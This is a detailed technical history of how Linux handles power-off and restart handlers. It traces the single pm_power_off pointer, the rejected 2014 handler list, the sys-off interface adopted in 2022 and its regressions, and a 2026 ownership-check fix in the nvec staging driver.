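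Insertion was nearly harmless because the code completed a new record before linking it in, so a concurrent traversal read either the old list or the new one. Removal was dangerous. The traversal saved the address of the next record before calling the current handler, and the function that removed a handler did not wait for a traversal to finish. If B, the next in line, unloaded while A's handler was running, B's memory could be freed immediately. If A's handler then failed, the kernel would follow the saved address into memory that B no longer occupied.

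Such an overlap is very unlikely. Holding a lock throughout would have prevented it, but could have made the power-off hang. The kernel may stop the other processors before it cuts the power, and if it stopped one that was holding the lock, the power-off would wait forever for a lock that nobody could release. Because the function exists only to shut the machine down, a rare crash may be better than making the shutdown depend on one more condition.

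### Torvalds's objection

By early November, 24 people had given the series an Ack, the kernel developers' term for formal approval. Roeck had tested it by compiling the kernel for many kinds of machine and running it in an emulator. On 6 November he asked Torvalds whether he was content with the plan for merging it. Torvalds replied within the hour in *Re: [PATCH v5 00/48] kernel* (2014), asking whether people agreed that the code made sense at all.

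He objected to mechanisms for registering callbacks (functions that other code will call later) in general, writing that when somebody adds one, "the end result tends to end up being an unmitigated disaster". He argued that people care about the order of the calls but have no sane way to express it, so they resort to ugly tricks for their own odd machines. He doubted that priorities would help, because he expected people to pick them at random. He thought the gaps between the named levels encouraged this, since anyone could claim to be one higher than "low". He also wanted to know how the first users of the list were already gaming their priority numbers.

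Torvalds did not explain why the priority numbers would go wrong, but the reason is easy to see. A driver's author knows one chip, but a priority ranks that chip's handler against every other handler that may ever share a machine with it, including some that nobody has written yet. When two drivers are first used together on a new board, the author of one looks up the other's number and chooses a higher one, which changes the order on every other board that uses both. After a few rounds of this, the order is an accident of past changes, and no one person is responsible for it. The single pointer at least could not hide a long queue of competing handlers.

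Some later events partly support him. In 2015 a developer signing as Frans in *[PATCH 01/44] kernel* joined another who was asking what had become of the series. The other developer had a board on which one driver had to set the power chip to "shut down" instead of "restart" before a second driver triggered it. He thought the list would work well if he could put the two in the right order. But Roeck had designed it for alternatives, each able to do the whole job. On this board the handlers would have been two steps of one procedure, and a change of priority, or the loss of the first driver, would have turned a power-off into a restart.

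### Roeck's reply and the maintainers' doubts

Roeck replied 46 minutes after Torvalds. He wrote that letting people say "one higher than X" was the whole idea, because he wanted an author to be able to have one method tried before another. Named levels were added only because reviewers asked for them. He said the existing arrangement had the same problem, but worse, since a machine could already contain several handlers with no order among them, and inserting or removing them was unsafe.

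He regarded priorities as an extra. Two handlers choosing the same number would not matter much, because the kernel would run every handler and one would hopefully succeed. He cared mainly that "the code is not racy anymore". He offered to implement any better idea that supported several handlers and safe registration.

Both of these claims went a little too far. In his own code comment, he accepted a race between removal and traversal, and the order does matter when one of the handlers cuts power only to the processor card. Torvalds, however, did not answer Roeck's main point in his message. He objected to a bad way of ordering handlers but offered no way to stop driver A from erasing driver B's handler. These problems are separable, so a list kept in order of registration, without priority numbers, would have prevented the erasure and left the order to chance, much as the pointer already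 did.

Rafael Wysocki, who maintained the kernel's power-management code, had raised a different doubt two weeks earlier. In *Re: [PATCH v2 01/47] kernel*, Wysocki (2014) pointed out that notifier chains traditionally call all their functions, because everything on the list needs to be notified of an event. Power-off needed a list of methods and a way to select one, and he thought a simple priority list was the natural choice. He conceded that a chain made sense if Roeck wanted a fallback, "although it is not exactly about notifications this time".

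On 6 November, about four and a half hours after Torvalds's message, Wysocki (2014) responded to version 5 in *Re: [PATCH v5 01/48] kernel*. He asked why the levels needed gaps between them and suggested five consecutive values, with a kernel warning if a driver chose anything outside the range. He had no other objections and would not press the point if nobody else saw a problem. Roeck (2014) replied in the same thread that he had left the gaps so that an author could place a handler between "low" and "default", but would remove them if that was necessary to get an Ack.

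He did so three days later. Version 6 had only five levels and warned about values out of range. It no longer encouraged authors to say "one higher than low", but they still had to rank their handlers against strangers'. Pavel Machek, who had earlier approved the central patch, said he didn't see how the new version addressed Torvalds's dislike of the idea of notifier chains.

On 11 November, in *Re: [PATCH v6 00/48] kernel*, Roeck (2014) shelved the series, saying that Torvalds and the power maintainers opposed it. He had concluded that supporting several power-off handlers was technically impossible without some kind of list or call chain. Wysocki's two messages were milder than Roeck's account suggests, but his consent had depended on nobody else seeing a problem, and Torvalds saw one.

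Roeck's logic is hard to fault. If two handlers exist and one can disappear, the kernel needs the address of the other, and one variable can't hold two addresses. Saving and restoring the pointer also creates a sort of list, but each driver holds one link privately, where no one can repair it. A critic who wanted no list had to argue that a machine should have only one handler, and then say which driver should give up its own.

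As a smaller step, Machek proposed that Roeck still tidy up the code that wrote directly to `pm_power_off`, so that a later switch to a list would be easy. If every driver had changed the pointer through one function, that function could also have taken a lock and checked who owned the entry, even with room for only one handler. In Roeck's last message in the thread, *Re: [PATCH v6 00/48] kernel* (2014), he agreed that the existing code was ugly but declined. He had done the work in his free time, had no need of it himself, and had already spent far longer on it than he expected. He wrote that "at some point one has to cut one's losses."

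### The list that Linux did accept, for restarting

The kernel already contained a list of almost the same design for restarting, also written by Roeck. On ARM processors, restart had depended on a single pointer, `arm_pm_restart`, which had the same weaknesses as `pm_power_off`. Roeck's commit *kernel: add support for kernel restart handler call chain* explains that the pointer supported only one restart method and that the kernel might call a driver while it was unloading.

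Some watchdog drivers had used a different method to restart the machine. A watchdog is a timer that resets the machine unless software keeps renewing it, so letting it run out is a crude way to restart. These drivers started their timers when the kernel notified all registered code that a restart was coming. Nobody could tell whether the rest of that code would finish its work before the watchdog fired.

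The restart list had the same guidance on priorities, with 0 for a last resort, 128 for the default and 255 for a handler that runs before all others. It used the atomic notifier chains that Roeck later found unsuitable for power-off. Roeck had expected the list to reach the kernel together with other developers' code that used it, but one such collection of code went in without it, and the kernel no longer compiled in some configurations. The list was then merged directly into Linux 3.18 to repair the build, as Roeck had asked in a note in the pull request *Merge tag 'restart-handler-for-v3.18'*.

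This and the size of the changes probably both contributed to the difference in outcome. The restart series had seven patches at version 6 (Roeck, 2014, *[PATCH v6 0/7] kernel*). It added a list beside the old pointer and left the pointer in place for drivers that still used it. The power-off series touched 192 files and ended by deleting `pm_power_off`. A maintainer could take the restart list without deciding that every machine should use it, whereas Roeck was asking for a decision on the design when he wrote to Torvalds about power-off.

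The restart list also provides some evidence about the objection. In January 2015 Geert Uytterhoeven registered the restart handler of a new driver for Renesas chips at priority 192. He explained in *power: reset: Add reset driver for R-Mobile platforms* (2015) that this would allow a watchdog driver to use 128. He was choosing his number with another driver in mind, as Torvalds had feared, but he picked a standard level and explained why in a sentence, so the result was far from a disaster. Two years later Sebastian Reichel, in *Re: [PATCH] power: reset: Add MAX77620 support* (2017), recommended the list to a colleague because it handled unregistering properly, letting a lower-priority handler take over when another was removed. He counted only four remaining assignments to the old ARM pointer. These two cases can't show that the ordering worked well everywhere, but they do show that the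 protection Roeck wanted against lost handlers was feasible.

### Reding's attempt in 2017

The colleague was Thierry Reding of the chip maker NVIDIA, who needed power-off for the Jetson TX1 board. The main processor could restart the board itself, but only a separate power-management chip could switch it off. Reichel told him that no list existed for power-off because Torvalds had intervened. In the same thread, Roeck (2017), *Re: [PATCH] power: reset: Add MAX77620 support*, called the episode by far his most frustrating experience of kernel development. Reding sympathised but said he shared the concerns of Torvalds and Wysocki.

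On 30 January 2017, Reding posted a small framework of his own as a request for comments (RFC), asking among other things whether Linux needed such a framework at all. In the cover letter, *[RFC 0/3] Add system power and restart framework* (Reding, 2017), he took the main criticism in 2014 to be that nobody had formally defined the priorities. He wanted drivers to describe what their hardware could do, and the kernel to use those descriptions to work out a good order for trying the handlers. Developers could convert drivers one at a time, since the kernel would still try the old pointer after the new handlers.

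The code in *[RFC 1/3] system-power* (Reding, 2017) had no field for capabilities in its records, so the kernel would have called handlers in the order in which they registered. The code's one improvement over Roeck's version was that a handler returned an error code when it failed, and the kernel printed a warning that identified the device.

Reding also took the opposite approach to Roeck on locking. The kernel held a lock while the new handlers ran, and removing a handler required the same lock, so a driver could not remove its handler while they were running. But the lock was a mutex, which puts waiting code to sleep, and code that runs with interrupts disabled must not sleep. Roeck had avoided locks because some machines reach the last step with interrupts disabled. The old pointer was still unprotected, because the kernel called it after releasing the mutex.

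A more important mistake for a shutdown path was in the draft's function for checking whether the machine could power off, which looked only at `pm_power_off`. On a machine whose only handler was of the new kind, it would have reported that power-off was impossible. Reding had marked the line as a temporary compatibility measure, but it shows how easily a migration can break the check even when the handler works.

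Machek replied the same day. On 31 January, Reding (2017) answered him by describing a longer set of patches that he had not yet sent to the list. They split a power-off into a preparatory step and a final one, and they gave handlers levels, so that on the Jetson the power-management chip would take precedence over the main processor. Reding distrusted the 2014 design, yet while working with a real board he arrived at a list of handlers ranked by level. Machek (2017), in *Re: [RFC 1/3] system-power*, told him that patches were easier to review on the mailing list but that there was no reason to send them yet. The thread ended there, after seven messages, and Linux kept using the single pointer until it adopted a handler list in 2022.

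## The list of power-off handlers adopted in Linux in 2022

In 2022 Linux adopted a list of power-off handlers after all. The kernel developer Dmitry Osipenko wrote the new interface, called sys-off, for Linux 5.19. A driver that uses it can remove its own handler without affecting other drivers' handlers. Linux kept the old pointer for drivers that had not switched, and the code connecting it to the new list failed twice within two weeks. An ARM machine crashed instead of halting, and then a PowerPC virtual machine would not power off.

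### A third attempt

Osipenko (2021), in *[PATCH v2 00/45] Introduce power-off+restart call chain API*, called his work the third attempt, after Roeck's and Reding's. He said devices built around a system-on-chip (a chip holding the processor and much of the surrounding circuitry) needed to call several power-off handlers in turn. The kernel supported this for restarting but not for powering off. He put restarting and powering off under one interface because drivers often do both.

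He also gave a real machine as an example, which Roeck's cover letter had not done. It was the Nexus 7, an ASUS tablet with an NVIDIA Tegra chip. When someone switches it off with a USB cable connected, the Tegra driver has to restart it into a bootloader mode that shows the battery status and then powers off. Without the cable, the driver should do nothing and let the next handler cut the power, but a single pointer leaves no next handler to call.

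Osipenko planned a gradual change. The kernel would first gain the new interface alongside the old pointer. The code for each processor family would then start calling the list, drivers would follow, and the old pointer would be removed only once nothing used it. His October 2021 version touched 49 files, compared with 192 for Roeck's, and converted just enough drivers to show how the interface worked in practice.

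Wysocki, who had doubts about Roeck's version in 2014, sent the finished code to Torvalds with other power-management updates. In *Merge tag 'pm-5.19-rc1-2'*, Torvalds reproduced Wysocki's summary, which describes the change as "power sequences support", and added nothing about priorities.

### Three stages and the rule about sleeping

A driver registers each function for one of three stages, and each stage has its own list. The table uses Osipenko's definitions from the merged code.

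| Stage | What its handlers do | May they sleep? | Earlier mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-off preparation | Get the hardware ready to lose power | Yes | The pointer `pm_power_off_prepare` |
| Power-off | Cut the power | No | The pointer `pm_power_off` |
| Restart | Restart the machine | No | The restart list of 2014 |

Code sleeps when it gives up the processor until something happens, such as a device reporting that a transfer is finished. Sleeping is safe during preparation, when the kernel is still running more or less normally. Afterwards, the kernel shuts down its core devices. On ARM machines, it then turns off interrupts and stops the other processors before it calls the power-off handlers. A handler that sleeps at that point may never wake, because the processor no longer accepts the interrupt that would wake it.

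This conflict had led Roeck to give up the kernel's atomic lists, whose functions must not sleep. Osipenko used an atomic list for the last stage and moved slow work to an earlier stage. This works for a driver that does slow work only to prepare for power-off, but not for one whose command to cut the power is itself slow.

When a driver removes its handler from the atomic list, the kernel waits until every processor walking the list has finished before letting the driver free its memory. This prevents a race that Roeck had decided to accept in his own list. The protection depends on every walk being short, which is another reason for the rule against sleeping, and it does not cover the old pointer, which a driver can still change during a power-off.

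Each handler receives a small record with three fields. One holds a value the driver chooses, usually the address of the data about its device. The other two are used only for restarts and give the kind of restart and an optional command string. The old functions took no arguments, so a driver had to keep the address of its device's data in a global variable, and a second chip of the same kind would have needed a second variable.

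A handler that cuts the power never returns. Otherwise, it returns either "done", after which the kernel calls the next handler, or "stop", after which the kernel calls no more handlers.

### What happens when a driver unloads

Suppose driver A registers at the default priority, 0, and driver B at 192, which puts B first. An administrator later unloads B. In simplified form:

```
load A:     register(POWER_OFF, priority 0,   A_off)    list = [A_off]
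load B:     register(POWER_OFF, priority 192, B_off)    list = [B_off, A_off]

unload B:   detach B from its device
                unregister(B_off)                       list = [A_off]
            free B's code

power off:  for each handler in list:
                if handler(data) == STOP: leave the loop
            # A_off runs and cuts the power
```

If the administrator unloads A instead, the list holds only `B_off`, and B cuts the power. With the single pointer, the machine would have been unable to power off in either case if the drivers cleared the pointer on unloading.

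B's author does not have to remember to unregister the handler, because B registers it through `devm_register_sys_off_handler`, a managed function like the one Roeck had proposed. In the version in *[PATCH v4 08/25] kernel* (Osipenko, 2021), the kernel adds the handler to the list and then records a clean-up action that removes it whenever the kernel detaches the driver from the device. If the kernel cannot record the action, it removes the handler at once and returns an error, so a handler never stays in the list without a clean-up action to remove it.

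The driver for a power-management chip called PFUZE100 used the older method. Its preparation function switched the chip's outputs to standby. When the driver unloaded, it set the global preparation pointer to NULL if it had earlier installed its function there, without checking whether the pointer still held that function. Osipenko switched the driver to managed registration and deleted its removal function. The change also removed the global variable that held the chip's address, because the handler now receives the address as an argument.

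Managed registration does not guarantee that the machine can still power off. If an administrator unloads the only driver with a power-off handler, the kernel correctly removes the handler, but the list is then empty and the next power-off only halts the machine. The interface does not prevent the unloading or warn about it.

The kernel runs managed clean-up actions after the driver's own removal function, in reverse order of registration. If that function closes the driver's connection to the chip, a useless handler therefore stays in the list for a moment. It is safest to make the connection managed as well and to register the handler last, so that the kernel removes the handler first.

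### What review changed

The rule on equal priorities changed several times between the versions of 2021 and 2022.

| Version | Default priority | Two handlers with the same priority |
|---|---|---|
| 4, November 2021 | 128 | The kernel prints a warning and registers both |
| 7, April 2022 | 128 | The kernel logs an error and registers both, with a ban to follow later |
| 8, May 2022 | 0 | The kernel allows it at 0 and refuses the second handler at any other number |

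Roeck had suggested requiring each handler to have a unique priority. In 2014 he had told Torvalds that two handlers with the same priority would not matter much, so he had apparently changed his mind, perhaps because of the restart list. Osipenko, in *[PATCH v7 04/20] kernel*, explained in a comment that handlers with equal priority run in the order they registered, "which is unreliable". Drivers may load in a different order from one start to the next, and the machine would then try a different power-off method.

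The final rule keeps that uncertainty at the default level, where most drivers are likely to be. Under the strict rule, however, if two unrelated drivers on the same board had both accepted the default, one of them would have lost its handler.

In April 2022 Wysocki reviewed version 7 in detail. He asked what "+- prio" meant in a comment on how to form additional levels from a standard level. Osipenko explained that an author could write "default plus one" or "default minus one". Torvalds had singled out this practice in 2014, but Wysocki objected only that the comment was unclear. Wysocki also disliked a shortcut that made the kernel read a priority of 0 as 128, since authors would have to look up what 0 did. He suggested setting the default to 0, and Osipenko did.

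Wysocki's other questions changed the structure. Version 7 used a blocking list for power-off, whose functions may sleep, and he asked why it was not atomic like the restart list. Osipenko called this a good catch, because a shutdown can run with interrupts off. Drivers also had to fill in a record with up to four functions and three priorities, which Wysocki thought was an extra complication. In version 8, a driver instead registers one function for one stage in a single call.

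To preserve the old behaviour, version 7 stopped after the first handler unless that handler's driver specified that others should follow. Since version 8, each handler's return value has determined whether the kernel tries the next one. The converted ACPI code returns "done", so the kernel tries the next handler if the ACPI code fails.

Michał Mirosław, in *Re: [PATCH v4 08/25] kernel* (2021), asked whether one list would be enough, with the kernel passing each function the stage it had reached. The preparation call could then also return whether a power-off was possible at all. Osipenko did not adopt this suggestion, which is relevant to what went wrong later, and instead had the code check whether the list was empty to determine if a power-off was possible.

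That check changed in version 8 as well, and the change caused the first regression. In version 7, the kernel reported that it could power off if the old pointer was set or the new list was not empty. Wysocki proposed a shorter form of this check but left out a "not", so his line would have reported that a machine with an empty list could power off. Osipenko did not copy this mistake, but he dropped the test of the pointer because version 8 added an entry to the list to represent it.

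### A halt that became a crash

A compatibility handler called whatever function the old pointer held, or returned if the pointer was empty. The kernel registered this handler at every boot, at the default priority, so if a driver still used the pointer, the kernel could call its function through the list without any change to the driver's code.

On 24 May 2022, Geert Uytterhoeven, in *Re: [PATCH v8 07/27] kernel/reboot* (2022), reported that the `poweroff` command no longer halted 32-bit ARM systems cleanly in linux-next, a shared tree where developers test changes before they reach the main kernel. For example, a Renesas board with nothing in the old pointer had previously printed "System halted". Now it printed "Power down" and then crashed with a kernel panic, the kernel's response to an unrecoverable error.

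The steps can be followed in his log and in the code:

1. The `poweroff` command asked the kernel to power off.
2. The kernel checked whether the handler list was empty. It contained the compatibility handler, so the kernel did not turn the request into a halt.
3. The kernel went through the power-off sequence, but nothing cut the power, because the old pointer was empty. Uytterhoeven noted that the compatibility handler did not seem to run at all. If it had run, it would have found the empty pointer and returned.
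4. With the machine still on, the kernel ended the process that had made the request. This was the machine's first process, which must never exit, so the kernel panicked.

The same code worked on 64-bit ARM because the pointer there held a function that calls the firmware. Both kinds of machine had the same entries in the list, so a tool that inspected only the list would have found no difference.

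The board's power stayed on in either case, but many administrators set the kernel to restart automatically after a panic. With that setting, a request to power off would have ended in a restart.

Osipenko (2022), in *[PATCH v8 07/27] kernel/reboot*, found the cause within half an hour. He had missed it because "all platforms that I tested have a power-off handler", so he had never tested a machine where the kernel should recognize that it could not power off. He moved the registration into the reboot system call, which programs use to ask the kernel to halt, power off or restart. The kernel then registered the compatibility handler only if the old pointer was set. Uytterhoeven confirmed that this worked, and the fix entered the main kernel together with the new interface.

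### A virtual machine that stayed on

The repair worked only for power-offs that begin with the reboot system call. On 5 June Michael Ellerman, in *Re: [PATCH v1] kernel/reboot* (2022), reported a PowerPC virtual machine that no longer powered off. He had traced the failure to this repair by bisection, repeatedly testing the version halfway between a good one and a bad one until a single change remained. The machine's driver still wrote to the old pointer, and the power-off began inside the kernel, without the system call. Nothing had registered the compatibility handler, so the kernel could not reach the driver's function through the list.

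Ellerman found that going back to registering the handler at every start made his machine work, but he was not sure that this was safe in general. The change would have brought back the panic on ARM. Osipenko replied the same day and identified two routes that he had missed. Some drivers start an orderly power-off themselves, and PowerPC's built-in debugger can call the power-off list directly.

The memory-controller driver that reacts to overheating could have failed in a different way. By then it used the new check to determine whether the machine could power off, and restarted the machine if the check returned false. On a board that relied on the old pointer, the list was empty outside the system call, so the driver would have restarted an overheating board that could switch itself off. Nobody reported this happening, but it follows from the code as merged.

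The second repair moved the registration to the last function before the handlers run, which every route passes through. It also made the check test the old pointer again. Osipenko, in *kernel/reboot*, credits Ellerman with testing the repair. The table compares the three arrangements.

| When the kernel registers the compatibility handler | Machine with no way to power off | Old-style driver, through the system call | Old-style driver, by another route |
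|---|---|---|---|
| At every start | Panics | Powers off | Powers off |
| In the system call, if the pointer holds something | Halts | Powers off | Stays on |
| In the last step, if the pointer holds something | Halts | Powers off | Powers off |

Testing any one column would have missed at least one of the faults. Someone who maintains a shutdown path therefore needs a list of everything that can trigger a shutdown, and some machines on which the shutdown should not run.

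The last arrangement can fail because registering a handler takes a small amount of memory, and the kernel cannot wait for memory to become free so late in a shutdown. If none is available, the registration fails and the kernel never calls the old pointer. In Osipenko's first draft of this repair, the kernel would then have returned without calling any handler, including those of drivers that had already switched. In the merged version, it still calls the other handlers on the list. Calling the pointer directly would have needed no memory, but the old handler would then have had no place in the order of priorities. The compromise seems reasonable, since a shortage of a few bytes is unlikely when nearly every process has ended.

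### A working handler in the wrong stage

Many ARM boards use power-management chips from Rockchip, and the Linux driver rk8xx supports several of them. Sebastian Reichel converted this driver to managed registration. Its power-off function sends a command to the chip over a bus (a shared set of wires), and the code for that bus may sleep, so he registered the function for the preparation stage, where sleeping is allowed.

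On the Asus C201, a Chromebook laptop, this disabled power-off. The laptop has no other way to switch itself off, so its list for the power-off stage was empty. The kernel checks only that list, so it turned every power-off into a halt. The function was in memory, correctly registered and able to cut the power, but the kernel never called it. On other boards the function ran but cut the power too early, so the kernel never shut down its core devices.

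In July 2024 Reichel proposed moving the function to the power-off stage. This was straightforward for chips on the I2C bus, because the relevant I2C drivers can complete a transfer without sleeping. The rk806 chip uses the SPI bus instead, and Rockchip's SPI driver always slept during a transfer. When he tried the power-off stage on a board with that chip, the kernel warned that the handler had slept while the kernel was going through the list.

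The board did switch off, as far as Reichel could tell. The log shows that the driver slept while reading the chip's register, which it has to do before writing the power-off command. This doesn't support another developer's guess that the command had already gone out by then and the warning was harmless. The power-off therefore depended on the driver waking up again, at a stage where the kernel doesn't guarantee that it will.

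Reichel's patch kept the SPI chips in the preparation stage as a workaround. Osipenko objected that the kernel would still skip part of its shutdown, and preferred to register no handler for those chips. The maintainer asked why Reichel did not fix the SPI driver instead, and suspected that the workaround would still be there in five years. Reichel answered that a small patch was easier to add to older kernel versions, whose users also needed their Chromebooks to switch off. In March 2025 developers were still asking the maintainer to accept the patch, and one of them had begun work on SPI transfers that do not sleep.

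The sys-off interface can't detect this kind of dependency because it records which function to call and in which stage, but not which other drivers that function needs or whether they can work with interrupts off. The rk8xx driver's developer would have had to read the code of two bus systems to learn this. A full power-off test on each type of board would have revealed the C201's fault on the first attempt.

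### How the priorities turned out

Torvalds had predicted in 2014 that authors would pick priorities at random and use tricks to get ahead of one another. The drivers converted for Linux 5.19 mostly used the named levels, and some explain their choice. The Tegra driver, for example, registers its restart handler at the low level because that handler resets only the processor, and registers its power-off handler at the firmware level so that it runs first. The earlier versions had reserved the firmware level for handlers that call firmware. The Tegra power-off handler only writes to the chip and restarts it, leaving the rest to the bootloader, so the author used the level more broadly than those versions had allowed to get the order he needed.

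In one clear case, Heiko Stübner used the kind of trick Torvalds expected. He was writing a driver for the controller in a QNAP storage device, which has to switch off its own parts before the Rockchip chip cuts the power. The Rockchip handler also ran in the preparation stage, so he worked around the conflict by giving his own handler a different priority. He welcomed Reichel's patch because his handler could then use the default priority in that stage. Separate stages were the better solution here because they let a handler run before the power is cut without relying on a priority number.

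The ban on equal priorities may encourage more such tricks. According to Osipenko's *kernel/reboot*, the kernel accepts only one handler at each priority level other than the default. If two drivers on a board both want the high level, one driver's author has to choose an adjacent number, and that number affects every other board that uses the driver.

The Rockchip and Tegra drivers report an error and stop loading if the kernel rejects their power-off handler, so the conflict is easy to notice when the machine starts. The ACPI code ignores the result of its registration. If another handler already held its priority level, a PC could lose its main power-off method without any message from that code.

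On this evidence, the "unmitigated disaster" did not happen, but the evidence covers only a few drivers whose authors publicly explained their choices or reported problems. The order of handlers did not cause either regression in 2022 or the fault on the C201. Osipenko's stages removed some of the need for priorities, but driver authors could now choose the wrong stage. A handler with the wrong priority still runs if those before it fail, whereas the C201's handler was in the wrong stage and never ran.

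## Linux drivers that still use the single pointer, 2022 to 2026

In July 2026, four years after Linux gained its list of power-off handlers, the old pointer `pm_power_off` was still in the kernel. Osipenko had planned to remove it once nothing used it, but some drivers still wrote to it. One of them, nvec, cleared the pointer whenever the driver was unloaded, even if the pointer held another driver's function. The code had a comment about the need for a check. One developer tried to add the check in 2025 but made a mistake, and another succeeded in 2026. The two-line check prevents only one of the two ways that unloading a driver can lose a working handler.

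### How far the conversion has gone

Andrew Davis, a developer at Texas Instruments, has done much of the converting. In *[PATCH v3 00/19] Remove pm_power_off use in drivers/power/reset* (2024), he called the pointer "legacy" and posted 19 patches for the kernel's directory of power-off and restart drivers, covering only the trivial cases. A typical patch, *[PATCH v4 17/19] power* (2024), switched one driver to device-managed registration, so that the kernel unregisters the handler when the driver is removed. The change made the driver nine lines shorter.

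The kernel also kept an older interface for restart handlers. The 2014 restart list had its own registration function, and Osipenko's interface added a second way to register handlers on the same list. Davis (2023), in *[PATCH RFC 1/5] kernel/reboot*, argued that having two ways to do the same thing is bad design, and proposed marking the older function as deprecated to discourage new uses. By March 2026, he was describing it as deprecated in patches that maintainers accepted.

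The work is slow, and the people doing it often can't test it. In August 2025 Davis posted six patches for another group of drivers. He had compiled them but owned none of the machines, so he asked others to test them. Zabel (2026), in *[PATCH 0/6] Remove register_restart_handler() from drivers/reset*, accepted all six about seven months later. Compiling a driver doesn't show that a board restarts, though people would notice a mistake in a restart handler sooner than one in a power-off handler.

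A conversion can also accidentally change the order of handlers. One of Davis's examples was a driver for LiteX, a toolkit for building custom chips. The old driver registered its restart handler at priority 128, the default on the old scale. The new function he used takes no priority and registers the handler at 0, Osipenko's default. Both kinds of handler are on one list, so the converted driver drops behind every unconverted driver at 128. This changes nothing on a board with one restart method, but on a board with two, the kernel may now try the other one first.

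In January 2026 Toradex, which makes computer modules, traced occasional restart failures on its products to the fallback in the list, which has also caused trouble. The first handler sent a small controller the command to reset the module and then returned, so the kernel called the next handler. That handler contacted the power chip through the firmware while the controller was still working, which could freeze the connection to the chip. Toradex added a delay to give the controller time to finish before the first handler returns.

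Some of the remaining drivers are hard to convert. Gilbert (2025), in *[PATCH] reboot*, proposed deleting the function `unregister_platform_power_off`, which nobody had used since 2022. Osipenko had added it, with a matching registration function, so that the code for particular machine types could stop using the pointer. He replied that he had written conversions for five drivers, including one for the OLPC XO-1 laptop, but had never sent them because the drivers depended on one another in complicated ways. He had no immediate plans to continue and left Wysocki to decide whether to keep the function. Gilbert remarked that most of the five seemed to be for old platforms.

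The unused function checks ownership. The caller passes the address of its own handler, and the kernel removes the registered handler only if the two match. Because the check is in shared code, a driver's author cannot forget it.

Counting the drivers that still use the pointer is also a poor way to measure how many machines can switch themselves off. Pflüger (2025), in *[PATCH v2 3/3] power*, found that the power-off driver for the SC27xx family of power chips had never run. It lacked the table that the kernel uses to match a driver to a device, and the chip's main driver did not create a device for it. He first proposed deleting the driver, but in June 2026 the maintainer accepted a different patch from him, which added a suitable table so that the driver would start automatically.

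### A check that the comment asked for

The nvec driver operates an embedded controller, a small separate processor that manages the keyboard, touchpad, battery and power in some NVIDIA-based netbooks, such as the Toshiba AC100. The driver is in "staging", the part of the kernel for drivers that do not yet meet its normal standards.

It could have left the pointer behind in 2014. Roeck (2014), in *[PATCH v5 33/48] staging*, moved nvec to his handler list at the default priority, "since we don't know any better". Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains staging, approved the patch. Torvalds's doubts about priorities find some support in Roeck's remark, but with his list, unloading nvec would have removed only nvec's own handler. After Roeck shelved the series, nvec went on using the pointer, and its removal code still ended like this in 2025:

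```
/* FIXME: needs check whether nvec is responsible for power off */
pm_power_off = NULL;
```

Programmers write FIXME to mark a known fault. Volkovsk (2025), in *[PATCH] Staging*, replaced these lines with a condition:

```
if (pm_power_off = nvec_power_off)
        pm_power_off = NULL;
```

The condition uses `=`, which stores a value in C, instead of `==`, which compares two values. It therefore overwrites the pointer with nvec's address. C treats that nonzero address as true, so the next line always runs and clears the pointer. Although the patch looked like a fix, it had the same final effect as the code it replaced.

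Kroah-Hartman replied, "I don't think you tested this :(". An automatic service that compiles proposed patches also reported warnings from two compilers, one of which suggested `==`. A simple test on a netbook might not have caught the mistake, because with nvec as the only power-off driver, the pointer would have been empty after unloading, as it should be. To catch it, the tester would have needed to put another driver's function in the pointer before unloading nvec, then check that it was still there.

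Hossu (2026), in *[PATCH 4/5] staging*, posted a correct comparison on 12 April 2026. His patch also cleared a second pointer, `nvec_power_handle`, which points to the data that nvec's power-off function needs. Dan Carpenter, reviewing it in *Re: [PATCH 4/5] staging* (2026), thought the comparison made sense and wondered why the original author had written a comment instead of a test. He saw no benefit in clearing the second pointer, since the driver was about to be removed.

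Hossu answered that nvec's function might somehow return to `pm_power_off` after the unloading, and that an empty pointer would then make the failure obvious, instead of letting the function silently use freed memory. Carpenter replied that this only exchanged one bug for another. An immediate crash is easier to diagnose, but neither outcome cuts the power, and Hossu dropped the line. What remained was a guarded clear:

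```
if (pm_power_off == nvec_power_off)
        pm_power_off = NULL;
```

The rest of the review concerned procedure. Carpenter approved the second version on 14 April. Hossu had meanwhile sent a third version, without the other patch in the series. It removed an incorrect reference to the commit that supposedly introduced the fault. Kroah-Hartman wrote on 26 April that he could not tell which patches belonged together, and asked for the whole series again. Hossu sent it the next day.

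The repair was in the kernel's development code by 2 July 2026, when the automatic compiling service, in *Re: [PATCH] staging* (2026), reported an error in somebody else's patch to nvec. Its listing of the file shows the guarded clear as existing code. The compiler rejected a different line and accepted the two that use `pm_power_off`, so the pointer still existed. Git, which stores the kernel's code, labels each version of a file with a number computed from its contents. A patch posted on 21 July starts from version 88c416ee0, the one that Hossu's *[PATCH v4 2/2] staging* (2026) produces.

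The other patch in his series fixed a different memory fault, in which nvec read a message after freeing the memory that held it. That fix spread quickly. OSV's *CVE-2026-72489* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws, lists fixes in seven release lines of Linux, the oldest being 5.10, but does not cover the guarded clear. Hossu's final patch for that change also lacks the tag that helps maintainers decide which older kernels need a fix, so many older kernels may still have the unconditional version.

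### What a guarded clear cannot restore

Suppose drivers A and B can both power off a machine, and both write to the single pointer and use a guarded clear. A loads first, then B overwrites A's address with its own. The result depends on which driver is unloaded.

| Event | Pointer | Drivers still able to cut the power | Result of a power-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loads | A | A | Powers off |
| B loads | B | A and B | Powers off |
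| then A unloads | B | B | Powers off |
| or B unloads | empty | A | Only halts |

The guard helps when driver A is removed first. A compares the pointer with its own function, finds B's function there, and doesn't change it. If B is removed first, the comparison succeeds and B clears the pointer. A is still loaded and its hardware still works, but the kernel no longer has the address of A's function, so the machine can't power off even though B followed the ownership rule.

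Carpenter described nvec as a driver that "just takes over the power off process", so it is in B's position whenever another driver has loaded first. In that case, Hossu's repair doesn't change what happens when nvec is unloaded. The repair helps only if another driver later takes over the pointer from nvec.

A guarded clear checks the pointer and then empties it, with no lock held across the two steps. Another driver could write its address between them, and nvec would then erase it. The order of nvec's removal code adds a small risk too. The code switches off the controller's events, removes the keyboard and other attached devices, and cancels pending messages before it checks and empties the pointer. If a power-off began partway through, the kernel would call a handler that the driver had already partly dismantled. Emptying the pointer first would be safer, because the machine would then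 halt instead of running half-removed code.

### How much unloading matters

During the review, Carpenter recalled that people were not supposed to unload modules on a production system because the `rmmod` command was only for debugging. He also argued that power-off in Linux was "a mess" and that developers should address the problem as a whole instead of in one driver. He asked whether the kernel should have a list of ways to shut down and a standard way to choose among them.

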